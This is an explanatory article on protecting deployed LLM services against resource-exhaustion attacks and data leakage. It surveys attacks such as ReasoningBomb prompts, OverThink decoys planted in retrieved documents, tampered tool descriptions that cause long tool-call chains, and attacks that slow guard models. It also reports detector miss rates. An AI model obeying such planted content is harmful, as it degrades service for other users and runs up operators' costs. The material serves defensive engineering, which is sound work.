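# Runtime protections for deployed AI systems against denial of service and sensitive data leakage

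## How a deployed AI system handles a request, and what needs protecting

Runtime protections are controls that act on a deployed AI system while it answers requests. They include limits on how much work one user can ask for, filters that search text for passwords or personal data, and rules on where the system may send information. Two of the failures they guard against are denial of service, where someone makes the system unavailable or too slow for legitimate users by exhausting a resource it needs, and sensitive data leakage, where the system gives out information that the recipient has no right to see. Most such systems are built around a large language model (LLM), a neural network that produces text piece by piece, and both failures depend a good deal on how it produces that text.

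### The path of one request

Suppose an employee asks her company's assistant to summarise a supplier's contract and email the summary to a colleague. The application first authenticates her to determine which documents and tools she may use and whose budget pays for the work. Her request then waits in a queue until a server has capacity. An input check scans the message using simple pattern matching or a guard model, which is a separate model that inspects text or proposed actions before the system lets them through.

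In the next step, retrieval, the application searches the company's files, finds the contract and copies passages from it into the model's input. The input also includes the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), descriptions of the available tools and any earlier turns of the conversation, so the employee's own sentence may be a small part of it. The model processes all of this input in a phase called prefill, then generates its reply in a phase called decode.

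To send the email, the model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and specifies what to do with it. Ordinary software runs the call and returns the result to the model as new input, which requires another prefill and decode. One request can go through this loop many times. At the end, an output check examines the reply and the application delivers it, often streaming it to the screen as the model writes.

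The order and number of these steps vary across real systems. Many check the input before queueing it, some retrieve documents only when the model outputs a request for them, and a large service has several queues.

### Where the time and memory go

An LLM reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often parts of words. During prefill, the server runs all the input tokens through the model in a single pass and stores two kinds of intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, in a KV cache. During decode, it generates the output one token at a time. According to *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026), each decode step processes one new token, adds its keys and values to the cache, and reads the entire cache to predict the next token. Without the cache, the server would have to recompute the keys and values of every earlier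 token at every step.

The cache takes up a lot of memory. *RAPID-Serve* (2026) approximates its size for one request as

$$\text{bytes} = 2 \cdot L \cdot S \cdot H \cdot D \cdot E$$

where the 2 stands for keys plus values, $L$ is the number of layers in the model, $S$ the number of tokens so far, $H$ the number of attention heads that store keys and values, $D$ the count of numbers per head and $E$ the bytes per number. For a model with 80 layers, 8 such heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number, that comes to about 328 kilobytes per token. A request with 10,000 tokens of input and output then holds about 3.3 gigabytes of accelerator memory while it is active.

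Prefill and decode strain different parts of the hardware. Arithmetic speed limits prefill, and a single long input can saturate a graphics processor (GPU), according to *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026). The computation also grows faster than the input length. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) puts the computation for a 32,000-token prompt at four times that for a 16,000-token prompt. That ratio applies only to attention, the part of the model that compares tokens with one another. Most of the remaining computation grows in proportion to length, so the overall factor should be between two and four.

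Each decode step does little arithmetic and spends its time reading data from memory, so servers batch requests, advancing many users' replies by one token in the same step. Modern systems use continuous batching, which lets requests join and leave the batch at any step, so nobody has to wait for the longest reply in a group to finish. Larger batches and longer sequences both make each step slower, so one user's very long request also slows the replies of others in the batch.

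*TaxBreak* (2026) notes that operators watch two delays. Time to first token is the wait between sending the request and receiving the first piece of the answer, including queueing and prefill. Time per output token measures how fast the rest arrives; Agrawal and colleagues give six tokens a second as typical reading speed. Retrieval lengthens time to first token because every added passage is more input to process, a problem *InferScale* (2026) aims to reduce. Reusing the KV cache shortens this delay, since in a conversation of several rounds the server can keep the cache for the existing history and process only what is new.

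### Why nobody knows how long the answer will be

A server can count the input tokens before it does any heavy computation, but it cannot count the output tokens in advance. The model picks each token at random from a weighted set of possibilities, and the reply ends when it picks a special end marker. The same prompt can therefore produce a short answer on one run and a very long one on the next.

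*Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) measured how much answer length varies for the same prompt, using 100 generated answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chat conversations. On average, the 99th-percentile answer to a prompt was 10.77 times as long as the median answer, and the longest tenth of the answers accounted for 35.7% of the total length.

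Their explanation is that the chance of stopping differs between answers. If every answer had the same chance $p$ of ending at each step, very long answers would be exponentially rare. But a model that has opened a bracketed data structure, say, will almost never stop before closing it, so some answers have a $p$ close to zero. If the density of such answers near zero behaves like $c\,p^{\alpha-1}$, for constants $c$ and $\alpha$, then the probability that the length $X$ exceeds $n$ tokens falls off only as a power of $n$:

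$$P(X > n) \sim \frac{c\,\Gamma(\alpha)}{n^{\alpha}}$$

($\Gamma(\alpha)$ is also a constant once $\alpha$ is fixed.) The density is an assumption, though the data give it some support. An exponential distribution fitted the lengths for 10.7% of the prompts, while the researchers' chosen heavy-tailed distribution, which has two free parameters, fitted 90.6%.

How much the lengths vary depends on the task. In the chat experiment, their standard deviation averaged 1.09 times their mean. For a set of coding problems, *Beyond Prediction* (2026) found a ratio of 0.10 to 0.20 with one model and 0.07 to 0.46 with a distilled DeepSeek reasoning model. An assistant with a narrow job is probably easier to plan for than a general chatbot.

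Ordinary requests and answers also vary widely in length. Agrawal and colleagues tabulate a 2024 trace of conversations on Microsoft's Azure cloud in which the median prompt had 928 tokens and the 99th-percentile prompt had 6,683. The median answer had 41 tokens and the 99th-percentile answer had 694. The trace predates the wide use of reasoning models, which write long intermediate text before they answer, so current outputs are likely to be much longer. Limits have to leave room for legitimate requests many times the typical size.

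### Availability and confidentiality

Availability means that legitimate users get their answers within a reasonable time. Confidentiality means that information reaches only the people entitled to it. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) takes both terms, along with integrity, from a taxonomy by the US standards institute NIST. Attackers violate integrity by changing what the model outputs. An attack on availability can leave the answer correct, so an operator who monitors only answer quality may miss it.

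Denial of service is the classic attack on availability. On ordinary networks, attackers usually send so many requests that connections or bandwidth run out. Gu and colleagues point out that an AI system has a second weakness, because one well-formed request of normal size can trigger far more computation than other requests, and filters that count requests or measure their size will let it through.

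A denial-of-wallet attack tries to run up the victim's bill. A company that rents its model and pays by the token may see no slowdown, because the provider has plenty of machines, and may discover the attack only when the invoice arrives.

Practitioners often organise these risks using a ranked list from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* groups denial of service and denial of wallet with model theft, in which someone queries a model often enough to train a copy of it. All three exploit the same missing control, a limit on how many queries a user can run. The recommended measures include limits on input size, quotas per user, timeouts, caps on queued actions, and a design that keeps some functions running under heavy load. OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* covers personal data, financial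 and health records, credentials, legal documents and confidential business information, as well as the training methods and source code of proprietary models.

OWASP has since revised the list in an edition dated August 3, 2026 (OWASP resource page, 2026). Sensitive Information Disclosure is still second, while Unbounded Consumption has moved from tenth to sixth and is now LLM06. LLM10 now refers to Improper Output Handling, so citations of these codes need to include the year. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary that quotes the new document, the consumption entry now centres on cost asymmetry, meaning that attackers can trigger expensive computation at almost no cost to themselves. Request limits no longer suffice, and the entry calls for controls that count tokens, spending caps and automatic cut-offs for agents (systems in which the model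 acts through tools).

The rankings are partly opinion. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that a vote among practitioners carried 75% of the weight and 6,639 recorded incidents carried the other 25%, the first time incidents had counted. It attributes the rise of Unbounded Consumption to the practitioners' votes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that the votes and the incident record agree closely on Sensitive Information Disclosure, so that risk's second-place ranking is better supported.

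### The routes by which data can leave

Sensitive data can get out of the assistant in several ways, and they do not all pass through the text of the final answer.

- Memorised training text. A model can reproduce passages from its training data, names and addresses included, when nobody has put the document in front of it.
- The system prompt and other hidden context. The 2026 edition of the OWASP list widened its entry on system prompts to take in tool descriptions, developer instructions and retrieved policy text. Its advice, as Invicti quotes it, is to assume that users can discover all of this. A password in the system prompt is not a secret.
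- Retrieved documents. If the search ignores the permissions of the person asking, the assistant can summarise a salary file for someone who could never have opened it.
- Another user's session. One of OWASP's 2025 scenarios is a user who receives a stranger's personal data in a response. A bug in shared storage can cause this without any attacker.
- Visible reasoning. The intermediate text of a reasoning model can contain details that the final answer leaves out, and some applications display it or write it to a log.
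- Tool calls. Emails, web requests and file uploads all carry data outward. So can a link or an image in the reply, if the software that displays the reply fetches the address automatically and the address has the data in it.
- Timing and size. Someone who cannot read an encrypted reply may still learn something from how quickly it comes and how large its pieces are. Gu and colleagues keep this side channel apart from attacks on availability, since the observer need not cause any extra work.

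A filter that searches the final reply for card numbers can help with the first four, but not with an email that the assistant sent halfway through the request or with the size of network packets.

### How to score a detector

Many of the defences against leakage depend on a detector that decides whether a piece of text is sensitive, and three numbers describe how well it does. Recall is the share of truly sensitive items that it finds. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Here are invented counts for 10,000 replies, 100 of which contain something sensitive:

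| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

Recall is 90 out of 100, or 90%, and the false-positive rate is 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. But because sensitive replies are rare, precision is only 90 out of 288, or about 31%, so more than two in three alarms are false. If 1,000 of the 10,000 replies were sensitive, the same detector's precision would rise to 83%, with the same recall and false-positive rate. Precision measured on a test set rich in sensitive text is therefore a poor guide to precision on a service where such text is rare.

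Measured detection rates also depend on whether replies or individual items are counted. If a detector finds four of the five phone numbers in a reply, counting by reply records a success and misses the leak that counting by item would record.

### What a runtime defence can change

Training has already set the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so a runtime defence cannot remove a memorised address or fix the model's susceptibility to misleading instructions. Telling the model not to reveal sensitive data does not help much either. OWASP's 2025 entry on disclosure recommends restrictions in the system prompt as a partial measure and warns that the model may not follow them.

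The operator can change everything around the model, including who can use it, how much input it accepts, which documents it receives, which tools it can reach and what part of its output is released. The OWASP project's leaders also focus on the surrounding system in the 2026 edition. Help Net Security quotes them as saying, "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." They want the system designed so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled.

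These controls differ in how reliable they are. A limit on output tokens holds for every request because the server counts the tokens and stops at the limit. A permission check on a document is about as reliable if the permissions are correct. A detector catches a problem only with some probability, and no check can retract a sentence once the application has streamed it to the user's screen.

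## How a few requests can exhaust an AI service

An attacker who can make each request take a lot of computation needs far fewer requests than a flood attack does. Gu and colleagues compare this with older attacks on text-pattern searches and hash tables, in which a short, valid input triggers a program's slowest case. For a language model, the slowest case is usually a very long output.

Who bears the cost depends on the pricing. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the provider's cost for one request as

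$$C \approx \kappa\,(L_{in} + L_{rp} + L_{out})$$

where $L_{in}$ is the number of input tokens, $L_{rp}$ the number of reasoning tokens that the model writes before its answer, $L_{out}$ the number of tokens in the answer and $\kappa$ the cost per token. The attacker chooses the input directly and drives the other two terms indirectly. On a fixed-fee subscription that limits only the number of messages, the provider pays for the extra tokens. Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who holds several such subscriptions, stays within each one's quota and breaks no content rule. A customer who pays by the token would mostly be attacking their own budget, unless someone else has planted the trigger in a document that the customer's assistant reads.

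### What an amplification factor measures

Gu and colleagues define the amplification factor of an attacking input $x$ as

$$AF_M(x) = \frac{M(x)}{\text{median of } M \text{ over matched ordinary inputs}}$$

$M$ can be generated tokens, delay, energy or another measure of resource use. "Matched" means the same model, settings, hardware and load, and a similar kind of task.

An attack can multiply output length by a large factor yet add relatively few tokens if the normal output is short. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, through its online interface. On school maths problems, the attack raised the average output from 240 to 2,860 tokens, a factor of 11.9. On Terminal Bench 2.0, a set of tasks in a command-line environment, it raised the average from 5,980 to 15,316 tokens, a factor of 2.6. But the attack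 added about 9,300 tokens per request on the command-line tasks, more than three times the roughly 2,600 it added on the maths problems.

### Long answers and long reasoning

The simplest target is output length. Some attacks make the model less likely to produce the end marker at each step, and others make it repeat itself until something outside the model stops it. Gu and colleagues point out that when an attack runs to the configured limit, the amplification factor is mostly the limit divided by the ordinary answer length. The median answer in the 2024 Azure trace had 41 tokens, so if a service with that traffic has a limit of 8,192 tokens, any attack that reaches the limit achieves a factor of about 200. Operators often leave the limit well above the ordinary answer length by default. One study in the survey looked at 1,455 public translation models and found that 1,370 had a maximum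 output of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs.

Reasoning models widen the range because they normally generate long intermediate text. Liu and colleagues built short, natural-looking prompts and tried them on ten models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The models generated 18,759 tokens per prompt on average, six to seven times as many as for ordinary queries, which implies roughly 2,900 tokens per ordinary query. ThinkTrap, another attack on reasoning models, works through a public interface without access to the model's internals. Gu and colleagues report that it uses 50 to 100 times as many tokens as standard requests. The two results may differ as much because of which requests were treated as ordinary as because of the attacks.

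*ReasoningBomb* also reports a ratio of 286.7 between the length of the output and the length of the attacker's prompt. This ratio shows how little the attacker has to type, which matters to a provider that meters only input. It is not an amplification factor, because if a server stops every reply at a fixed number of tokens, halving the prompt doubles the ratio while the server does slightly less work.

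### Retrieved text that sets off long reasoning

A user may unknowingly send a request that takes a lot of computation. In the OverThink attack, someone places a decoy reasoning problem in public content, and an application later feeds that content to a reasoning model along with a user's question. The model works on the decoy as well as the question, so the user gets a correct answer after a long wait. According to Gu and colleagues, the overhead reached 46 times with decoys that suit any document and 7.8 times with decoys fitted to the document's subject. If the application charges by use, the user or the application's owner also pays for the extra computation.

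Those figures are maxima, and the attack can have much less effect under other conditions. Miao and colleagues ran four variants of OverThink as baselines on three open models and three sets of maths problems. Average output length ranged from about half to about seven times the ordinary length, and several variants made replies shorter. Miao and colleagues were promoting a rival attack and did not recreate the original test, so their results do not refute the higher figures, but they do suggest that not every planted document will cause a 46-fold increase.

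An attack on document retrieval in the survey raised token consumption by up to 13.1 times, with a success rate above 90%. Its effect depends on whether the application collects the planted document, ranks it highly enough to use it and trusts its source. Limits on individual users do little against this attack, because the planted document can slow the service for many users who each send one reasonable question.

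### Chains of tool calls

An agent can do a great deal of work without writing any single long reply, because every tool call sends it through another loop of prefill and decode. Suppose every round adds 1,000 tokens to the history. A server that reprocesses the whole history each time handles 1,000 tokens in round one, 2,000 in round two, and so on. After $k$ rounds it has processed

$$1{,}000 \cdot \frac{k(k+1)}{2}$$

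tokens, or 210,000 after 20 rounds. Reusing the KV cache avoids most of this repeated prefill, but the cache then takes up memory for as long as the server keeps it.

The Beyond Max Tokens attack exploits this loop by changing only the text that describes a tool in systems that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools. Gu and colleagues report chains of more than 60,000 tokens across six models, with cost per query up to 658 times the ordinary level. The agents still completed their tasks. Limiting the length of each reply does not limit the total tokens used, because every step can stay below the limit.

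Safety checks can also become a bottleneck, because an attacker can slow down a reasoning model used as a check. In another attack from the survey, hostile text made guard models generate 13 to 63 times as many tokens as usual and raised delay by up to 148 times. A single poisoned document could starve other agents that shared the same guard model.

### Contention for memory and the queue

Long requests also keep memory away from others. An answer of $n$ tokens adds one token to the KV cache at every step, so it holds about $n/2$ tokens on average over $n$ steps. Leaving the input aside, its total use of memory over time is about

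$$\frac{n}{2}\cdot n = \frac{n^2}{2}$$

in units of one cached token held for one step. An 18,800-token answer is 37.6 times as long as a 500-token answer, but by this measure it occupies about 1,400 times as much cache. For the 80-layer model whose cache needs 328 kilobytes per token, it ends up holding about 6.2 gigabytes.

When the cache is full, the scheduler (the software that decides which request runs next) has to make new requests wait or interrupt running ones. Waiting behind a request that cannot yet proceed is called head-of-line blocking. Interrupting a request, called preemption, can waste work if the server discards the cache and has to rebuild it later. The Fill and Squeeze attack targets both effects. Gu and colleagues report that it made the first token take 20 to 280 times as long to arrive. In the configurations they tested, long outputs alone did less damage than direct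 pressure on the scheduler and cache. An operator who watches only tokens per request could miss the attack, because the harm also depends on how many requests hold memory at once.

The table gives the figures that the survey reports for four of these attacks.

| Attack | What grows | Reported increase | Measured as |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBomb | Reasoning and answer length | 6–7 times | Generated tokens, against ordinary queries |
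| OverThink | Reasoning over retrieved text | Up to 46 times (general decoys); up to 7.8 times (fitted decoys) | Reasoning overhead, with the answer still correct |
| Fill and Squeeze | Waiting for the scheduler and KV cache | 20–280 times | Time to first token |
| Beyond Max Tokens | Chain of tool calls | Up to 658 times | Cost per query |

These rows can't be ranked against each other because they measure different effects. A 20-fold increase in the wait for the first word may come from queueing rather than a 20-fold increase in computation, and users of an idle machine may not notice a 20-fold increase in tokens. Each study also used its own baseline requests, models and output limits, and some rows give maxima while ReasoningBomb's gives an average. None of the four figures accounts for the resources the attacker used.

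### What one request in ten can do to capacity

Consider a server that generates 10,000 tokens a second. If ordinary answers take 500 tokens, it can serve 20 requests a second. Now let 10% of requests take 18,800 tokens, about the *ReasoningBomb* average. The mean length becomes

$$0.9 \times 500 + 0.1 \times 18{,}800 = 2{,}330 \text{ tokens}$$

and capacity falls to $10{,}000 / 2{,}330$, or about 4.3 requests a second. Only 3.9 of those are legitimate. The hostile tenth of the traffic takes 81% of all the tokens.

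Even fewer hostile requests can fill a service that has less spare capacity. At 15 ordinary requests a second, the server uses 7,500 tokens a second and has 2,500 left. Eight long requests a minute consume all of that. A monitor that counts requests would record an increase of less than 1%.

A service that normally does heavy reasoning starts with less capacity but loses a smaller share of it to hostile requests. If legitimate answers take 2,900 tokens, as the *ReasoningBomb* comparison implies, the server can handle 3.4 requests a second when all of them are legitimate and 2.2 when a tenth are hostile. Capacity therefore falls by about 35%, compared with 79% in the first case.

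The arithmetic ignores prefill and treats 10,000 tokens a second as fixed, although long sequences slow each decode step and batch size changes total speed. Liu and colleagues simulated a service with 10% hostile traffic and a limit of 32,000 tokens per response. The hostile requests took 64.3% of computing time and roughly halved the throughput of legitimate ones. The loss was smaller than in the first example but still far out of proportion to the number of hostile requests.

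### A server test with 10% hostile traffic

Miao and colleagues developed an attack that places text before a question to make the model repeatedly reconsider its answer. They tested it on a server that ran a 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model on one Nvidia A800 GPU and received 20 requests a minute. When 10% of the requests were hostile, or two a minute, time to first token doubled or tripled and generation speed fell from about 80 tokens a second to below 60. Hostile requests caused noticeable fluctuations even when they made up 1% of the total.

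They then emulated a fuller service to test defences. Requests arrived every two to four seconds for 3,000 seconds. An attacker sent a tenth of the requests, using 20 accounts and five internet addresses, while 200 ordinary accounts sent light traffic. The table shows some of the results. "Running requests" is the number of requests in progress at once.

| Setting | Running requests | Time to first token (ms) | Tokens per second |
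|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic only | 2.2 | 22.4 | 78.8 |
| Attack, no defence | 17.4 | 40.1 | 60.3 |
| Output limit of 8,192 tokens | 6.2 | 30.0 | 71.3 |
| Limits on each user's rate | 16.4 | 42.9 | 56.0 |
| Stopping suspicious replies early | 26.0 | 68.0 | 44.2 |
| Blocking an attacker with one address | 7.4 | 36.8 | 60.1 |
| Blocking an attacker who changes address | 19.3 | 43.8 | 52.9 |
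| Filter for improbable input text | 11.0 | 38.8 | 58.8 |
| Detecting repetition in output | 9.1 | 39.6 | 58.6 |
| Second model judging the reasoning | 6.2 | 31.4 | 67.5 |

No defence brought the service back to normal. The output limit helped because it shortened the longest replies. Rate limits did little because the hostile accounts sent requests no faster than the ordinary ones. Checks on completed output saved little work because the server had generated 10,000 to 15,000 tokens on average by the time they could flag a reply.

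Some of the other differences are hard to explain. The repetition detector fired only ten times and banned three accounts for 600 seconds each. If the attacker spread requests evenly over 20 accounts, those bans removed about 3% of the hostile traffic, yet the number of running requests nearly halved. Early stopping did worse than no defence. Miao and colleagues attribute this to later attack requests taking up the freed capacity, but requests arrived on a set schedule, so ending some early should have left fewer running. The runs probably varied considerably for reasons unrelated to the defences, so the table is weak evidence for ranking the defences with middling results.

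### Why detectors miss these requests

Early attacks often used meaningless strings, which a filter can catch by measuring perplexity (how improbable a text is according to a language model). Liu and colleagues trained their prompts to read like ordinary questions and tested them against detectors. Input checks missed 99.8% of the attacks, output checks missed 98.7%, and a stricter combination of both missed 98.4%.

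Their explanation is that a detector can separate hostile from ordinary traffic only to the extent that the prompts or the replies differ statistically. When a natural question produces coherent, apparently serious reasoning, a detector has little to measure except the reasoning's length, and a legitimate hard problem can produce reasoning just as long. Miao and colleagues had the same difficulty with their second model, which missed up to 65.6% of the hostile reasoning it evaluated.

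Gu and colleagues take the *ReasoningBomb* result as a reason to doubt the detectors tested. The result does not establish that every future detector will fail, but it does show that an operator should not rely on recognising hostile intent to keep a service available. A limit on how much work the service does for each request applies whether or not anyone has identified the request as an attack, though it can also cut off legitimate long answers.

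### When extra work becomes an outage

In the emulated service above, the attack multiplied the number of running requests by eight but did not make the service unavailable. Time to first token rose from 22 to 40 milliseconds, which hardly anyone would notice. The model still generated text about ten times as fast as people read, and the KV cache was only 17% full.

Whether a slowdown matters depends first on how much of the total waiting time the affected stage accounts for. Gu and colleagues give a simple model for stages that run one after another. If an attack slows one stage by a factor $A$, and that stage normally takes a fraction $f$ of the total time, the whole request slows by

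$$A_{total} = 1 + f(A-1)$$

Let $T$ be the normal total time and $D$ the deadline. The request misses its deadline only if

$$A > 1 + \frac{D/T - 1}{f}$$

Slowing one stage of a request delays the whole request less when that stage takes up a small share of the total time. Suppose a request normally takes 4 seconds and the application times out after 30. If generation accounts for 90% of the time, slowing it by a factor of 8.2 reaches the deadline. If a guard model accounts for 5%, an attacker has to slow that check by a factor of 131. The 148-fold delay reported for attacks on guard models would be enough, but most of the other slowdowns in this section would not. The same effect appeared in autonomous driving, where an attack on the object-tracking stage of a camera system slowed that stage by about 454 times and the whole pipeline by 28 times.

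The formula covers a single request on an otherwise unchanged system. On a shared server, spare capacity matters at least as much. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and one server, average time in the system is the normal service time divided by $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the fraction of capacity in use. Raising use from 50% to 75% doubles this time, and raising it from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. Real AI servers process requests in batches and do not follow this formula exactly, but their delays also rise steeply as they fill up. In one experiment that Gu and colleagues describe, altered images caused small devices to pass more work to a shared cloud model, increasing demand on it by a factor of 2.16. Because the service was already near capacity, the 99th-percentile delay for legitimate users rose by a factor of 2.3 to 12.8, depending on the pattern of arrivals.

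When work arrives faster than a server can finish it, a backlog builds. If the earlier server, which can process 10,000 tokens a second, receives 15 requests a second and a tenth of them are hostile, about 35,000 tokens of work arrive each second. After one minute, the backlog is 1.5 million tokens. If the attack then stops but 15 ordinary requests still arrive each second, the server has 2,500 tokens a second to spare and needs ten minutes to catch up. Users who give up and try again can prolong the delay, particularly if the server keeps working on the requests they abandoned.

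Existing caps and timeouts can prevent that build-up, but the service may then cut answers short or discard data. Its response times can look normal on a dashboard even when it returns little that anyone can use. Miao and colleagues limited replies to 16,384 tokens in their main experiments. On the school maths problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 70.4% under attack, mainly because many replies reached the limit before giving a final answer. Gu and colleagues report that, in an attack on a chain of several models, the operator's protections left a choice between a near-total collapse in throughput and discarding 96.7% of the data.

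### Telling an attack from an ordinary outage

A faulty software update, a loss of machines or an unexpected surge in legitimate use can also cause slow first words, long queues and refused requests, so these symptoms do not identify the cause of an outage. These experiments do not show that hostile requests caused the outages of 3 September 2026. Establishing that would require evidence from the providers' incident reports or traffic records.

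Traffic records can help narrow down the cause of a slowdown. A flood raises the number of requests, whereas resource-heavy requests may barely change that number but raise tokens per request, tool calls per task or the time each request holds memory. Planted documents should cause unusually long reasoning for users who have little in common except a source that their assistants read. But a software change that makes a model reason longer can look much the same, so an investigator also needs to compare the start of the slowdown with recent releases and check whether the extra work is linked to particular accounts or documents.

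## Limits on the work one request can cause

An operator can limit the work each request may cause without judging whether the request is an attack. But the limit restricts only the quantity being counted, so the operator has to choose carefully what to count and at what point.

### Counting before or after the work

An admission cap limits the work that may enter an expensive stage. The simplest example is a maximum input length, where the server counts the tokens and refuses an oversized request before prefill starts. An emission cap limits the results that leave a stage. It always reduces the work passed to later stages, but it reduces the stage's own work only if the stage stops when it reaches the cap.

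A limit on a system's output does not necessarily limit the work done to produce it. An object detector in a camera system proposes many overlapping boxes, then compares them with one another to remove duplicates. One study in the latency survey by Gu and colleagues lowered the maximum number of boxes a detector could report from 300 to 10. Under four attacks, the number reported fell from 152–300 to 6–8, close to the normal five. But the software applied this limit after finishing the comparisons, so the result is no evidence that the detector ran faster. Limiting the number of boxes that enter the comparison would have bounded that work.

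An output-token cap limits both the length of a language model's output and the number of decode steps, since each token takes one step and the server stops at the limit. The cap doesn't limit prefill, when the model processes the input. A request with 100,000 input tokens and a limit of one output token still requires a full prefill, so a server needs a limit on each phase.

The input limit has to count everything the model will read. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a set of spending controls for agents, counts the complete request just before sending it, including the system prompt, tool descriptions and conversation history. An application that checks only what the user typed will miss a long document that retrieval adds afterwards. Truncating an oversized input is risky because the missing part may contain a permission or an unfinished task. When a summary passed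 between subtasks is too long, *Bounded Autonomy* rejects it or follows a defined exception procedure.

### What an output cap does to capacity

The server in the earlier example generates 10,000 tokens a second. Ordinary answers take 500 tokens, and when a tenth of requests take 18,800, capacity falls from 20 requests a second to 4.3. With a cap of 2,000 output tokens, the mean length under attack becomes

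$$0.9 \times 500 + 0.1 \times 2{,}000 = 650 \text{ tokens}$$

and capacity recovers to about 15.4 requests a second, of which 13.8 are legitimate. The hostile requests' share of all tokens falls from 81% to 31%. The effect on memory is larger, because cache use over time grows with the square of the answer's length. Each hostile answer is 9.4 times shorter and occupies about 88 times less cache, leaving the input aside.

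The cap also cuts off every legitimate answer that needs more than 2,000 tokens, and the calculation assumes there are none. In the chat experiment described earlier, the 99th-percentile answer to a prompt was on average 10.77 times as long as the median. At that ratio, a prompt with a median answer of 500 tokens would produce answers longer than about 5,400 tokens 1% of the time, so the cap would cut off more than 1% of its answers.

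On a reasoning service whose legitimate answers average 2,900 tokens, the same cap would make many answers useless. A cap of 8,000 tokens would be more realistic but would recover less capacity. With a tenth of requests hostile, the service could handle 2.9 requests a second, compared with 2.2 without a cap and 3.4 without an attack. A cap is less likely to harm legitimate answers where a task has a natural maximum length, as translation does, than where nobody knows how hard the next question will be. An operator who runs several kinds of task can therefore do better with a separate cap for each.

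The operator also needs to know which tokens the cap counts. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, claims that providers of reasoning models bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the output limit does not cover. An operator can test this for a particular provider by setting a low limit and comparing it with the billed token usage.

### Time limits and repetition checks

A time limit helps when the work is hard to count in advance, such as when a tool queries an outside website. However, the amount of work a request can do within the limit depends on how busy the system is. In the emulated service in the previous section, a 30-second limit would allow about 2,360 tokens in ordinary conditions and 1,810 during the undefended attack, so legitimate answers would reach the limit more often during the attack.

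A time limit saves capacity only if the server stops computing when the limit expires. If the application only closes the user's connection, the model may keep generating an answer that nobody will receive. Cancelling can also leave the cost uncertain because, as Khan notes, a provider may omit the final usage figures for a cancelled stream.

Repetition checks end a request that seems to be repeating itself without making progress. They catch a model that keeps writing the same phrase, but they can miss long reasoning that stays coherent. Repetition is easier to detect in agents, because software can compare their actions. Chen and colleagues put the arguments of recent tool calls into a standard form and look for identical calls, repeated errors and long stretches in which the application's records do not change. An agent that legitimately checks a delivery every few minutes can produce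 the same pattern, so the thresholds probably need to differ between tools.

### Reasoning budgets

A reasoning model that uses its whole output allowance on intermediate text returns no answer. A separate reasoning budget prevents this by ending the reasoning early enough to leave room for a reply. Methods for controlling reasoning length range from enforced limits to requests the model may ignore, and the survey ranks them by what they guarantee.

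An enforced limit guarantees a maximum number of tokens, whatever the attacker's prompt contains.

Statistical stopping tries to end reasoning when more of it would be wasted. Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, monitor a score $s_t$ for how confident the model would be if it answered after step $t$. Reasoning stops at

$$\tau = \min\{\,t : s_t \ge \lambda_+ \ \text{or}\ s_t \le \lambda_-(t)\,\}$$

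The upper threshold $\lambda_+$ stops the model once it is confident. The lower threshold $\lambda_-(t)$ changes with the number of steps and stops the model if its confidence has not risen enough by that point. Without the lower threshold, a model working on a problem it cannot solve might never become confident enough to reach the upper one, and would use the entire budget.

Stopping at the upper threshold counts as an error if the answer is wrong. For stopping at the lower threshold, the loss is the share of remaining steps, including the current one, at which the model would have had the right answer. For example, if reasoning stops at step 5 of 10 and the answer would have been right at steps 8, 9 and 10, the loss is three out of six, or 0.5. Wang and colleagues test many thresholds on a validation set with known answers, keep those with acceptable estimated error, and choose the one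 that wastes the least computation.

This procedure controls the error rate, with high probability, on questions that resemble the validation set. It does not guarantee a limit on the number of tokens an attacker can make the model generate. An attacker picks questions that do not resemble the validation set, and a question that makes the model's confidence rise slowly could keep it reasoning up to the maximum. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) applies similar statistics to a different decision, whether to submit an answer. It starts with a fixed reasoning budget and bases the decision on the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which controls how often the system submits a wrong answer.

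Learned length control changes the model itself. According to the survey, CoT-Valve adjusts the weights along a single direction that makes reasoning longer or shorter. On school maths problems, it shortened the average reasoning from 741 to 225 tokens and reduced accuracy by less than 0.2%. A user cannot remove this change by rewriting the prompt, but the model can still produce a very long output.

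The weakest methods rely on prompting the model to be brief. TALE estimates how many tokens a question needs and writes that budget into the prompt. Concise CoT tells the model to reason briefly, which shortened responses by about 48% with little loss of accuracy outside mathematics. The model may not follow the instruction, and anyone who controls the prompt can delete it.

| Control | Example | What it guarantees | Test under attack |
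|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced limit | Token cap | A maximum number of tokens | Yes |
| Statistical stopping | Conformal Thinking | An error rate on questions like the validation set | None reported in the survey |
| Learned length control | CoT-Valve | Nothing; reasoning is shorter on average | None reported in the survey |
| Instruction | TALE, Concise CoT | Nothing; the model may comply | None reported in the survey |

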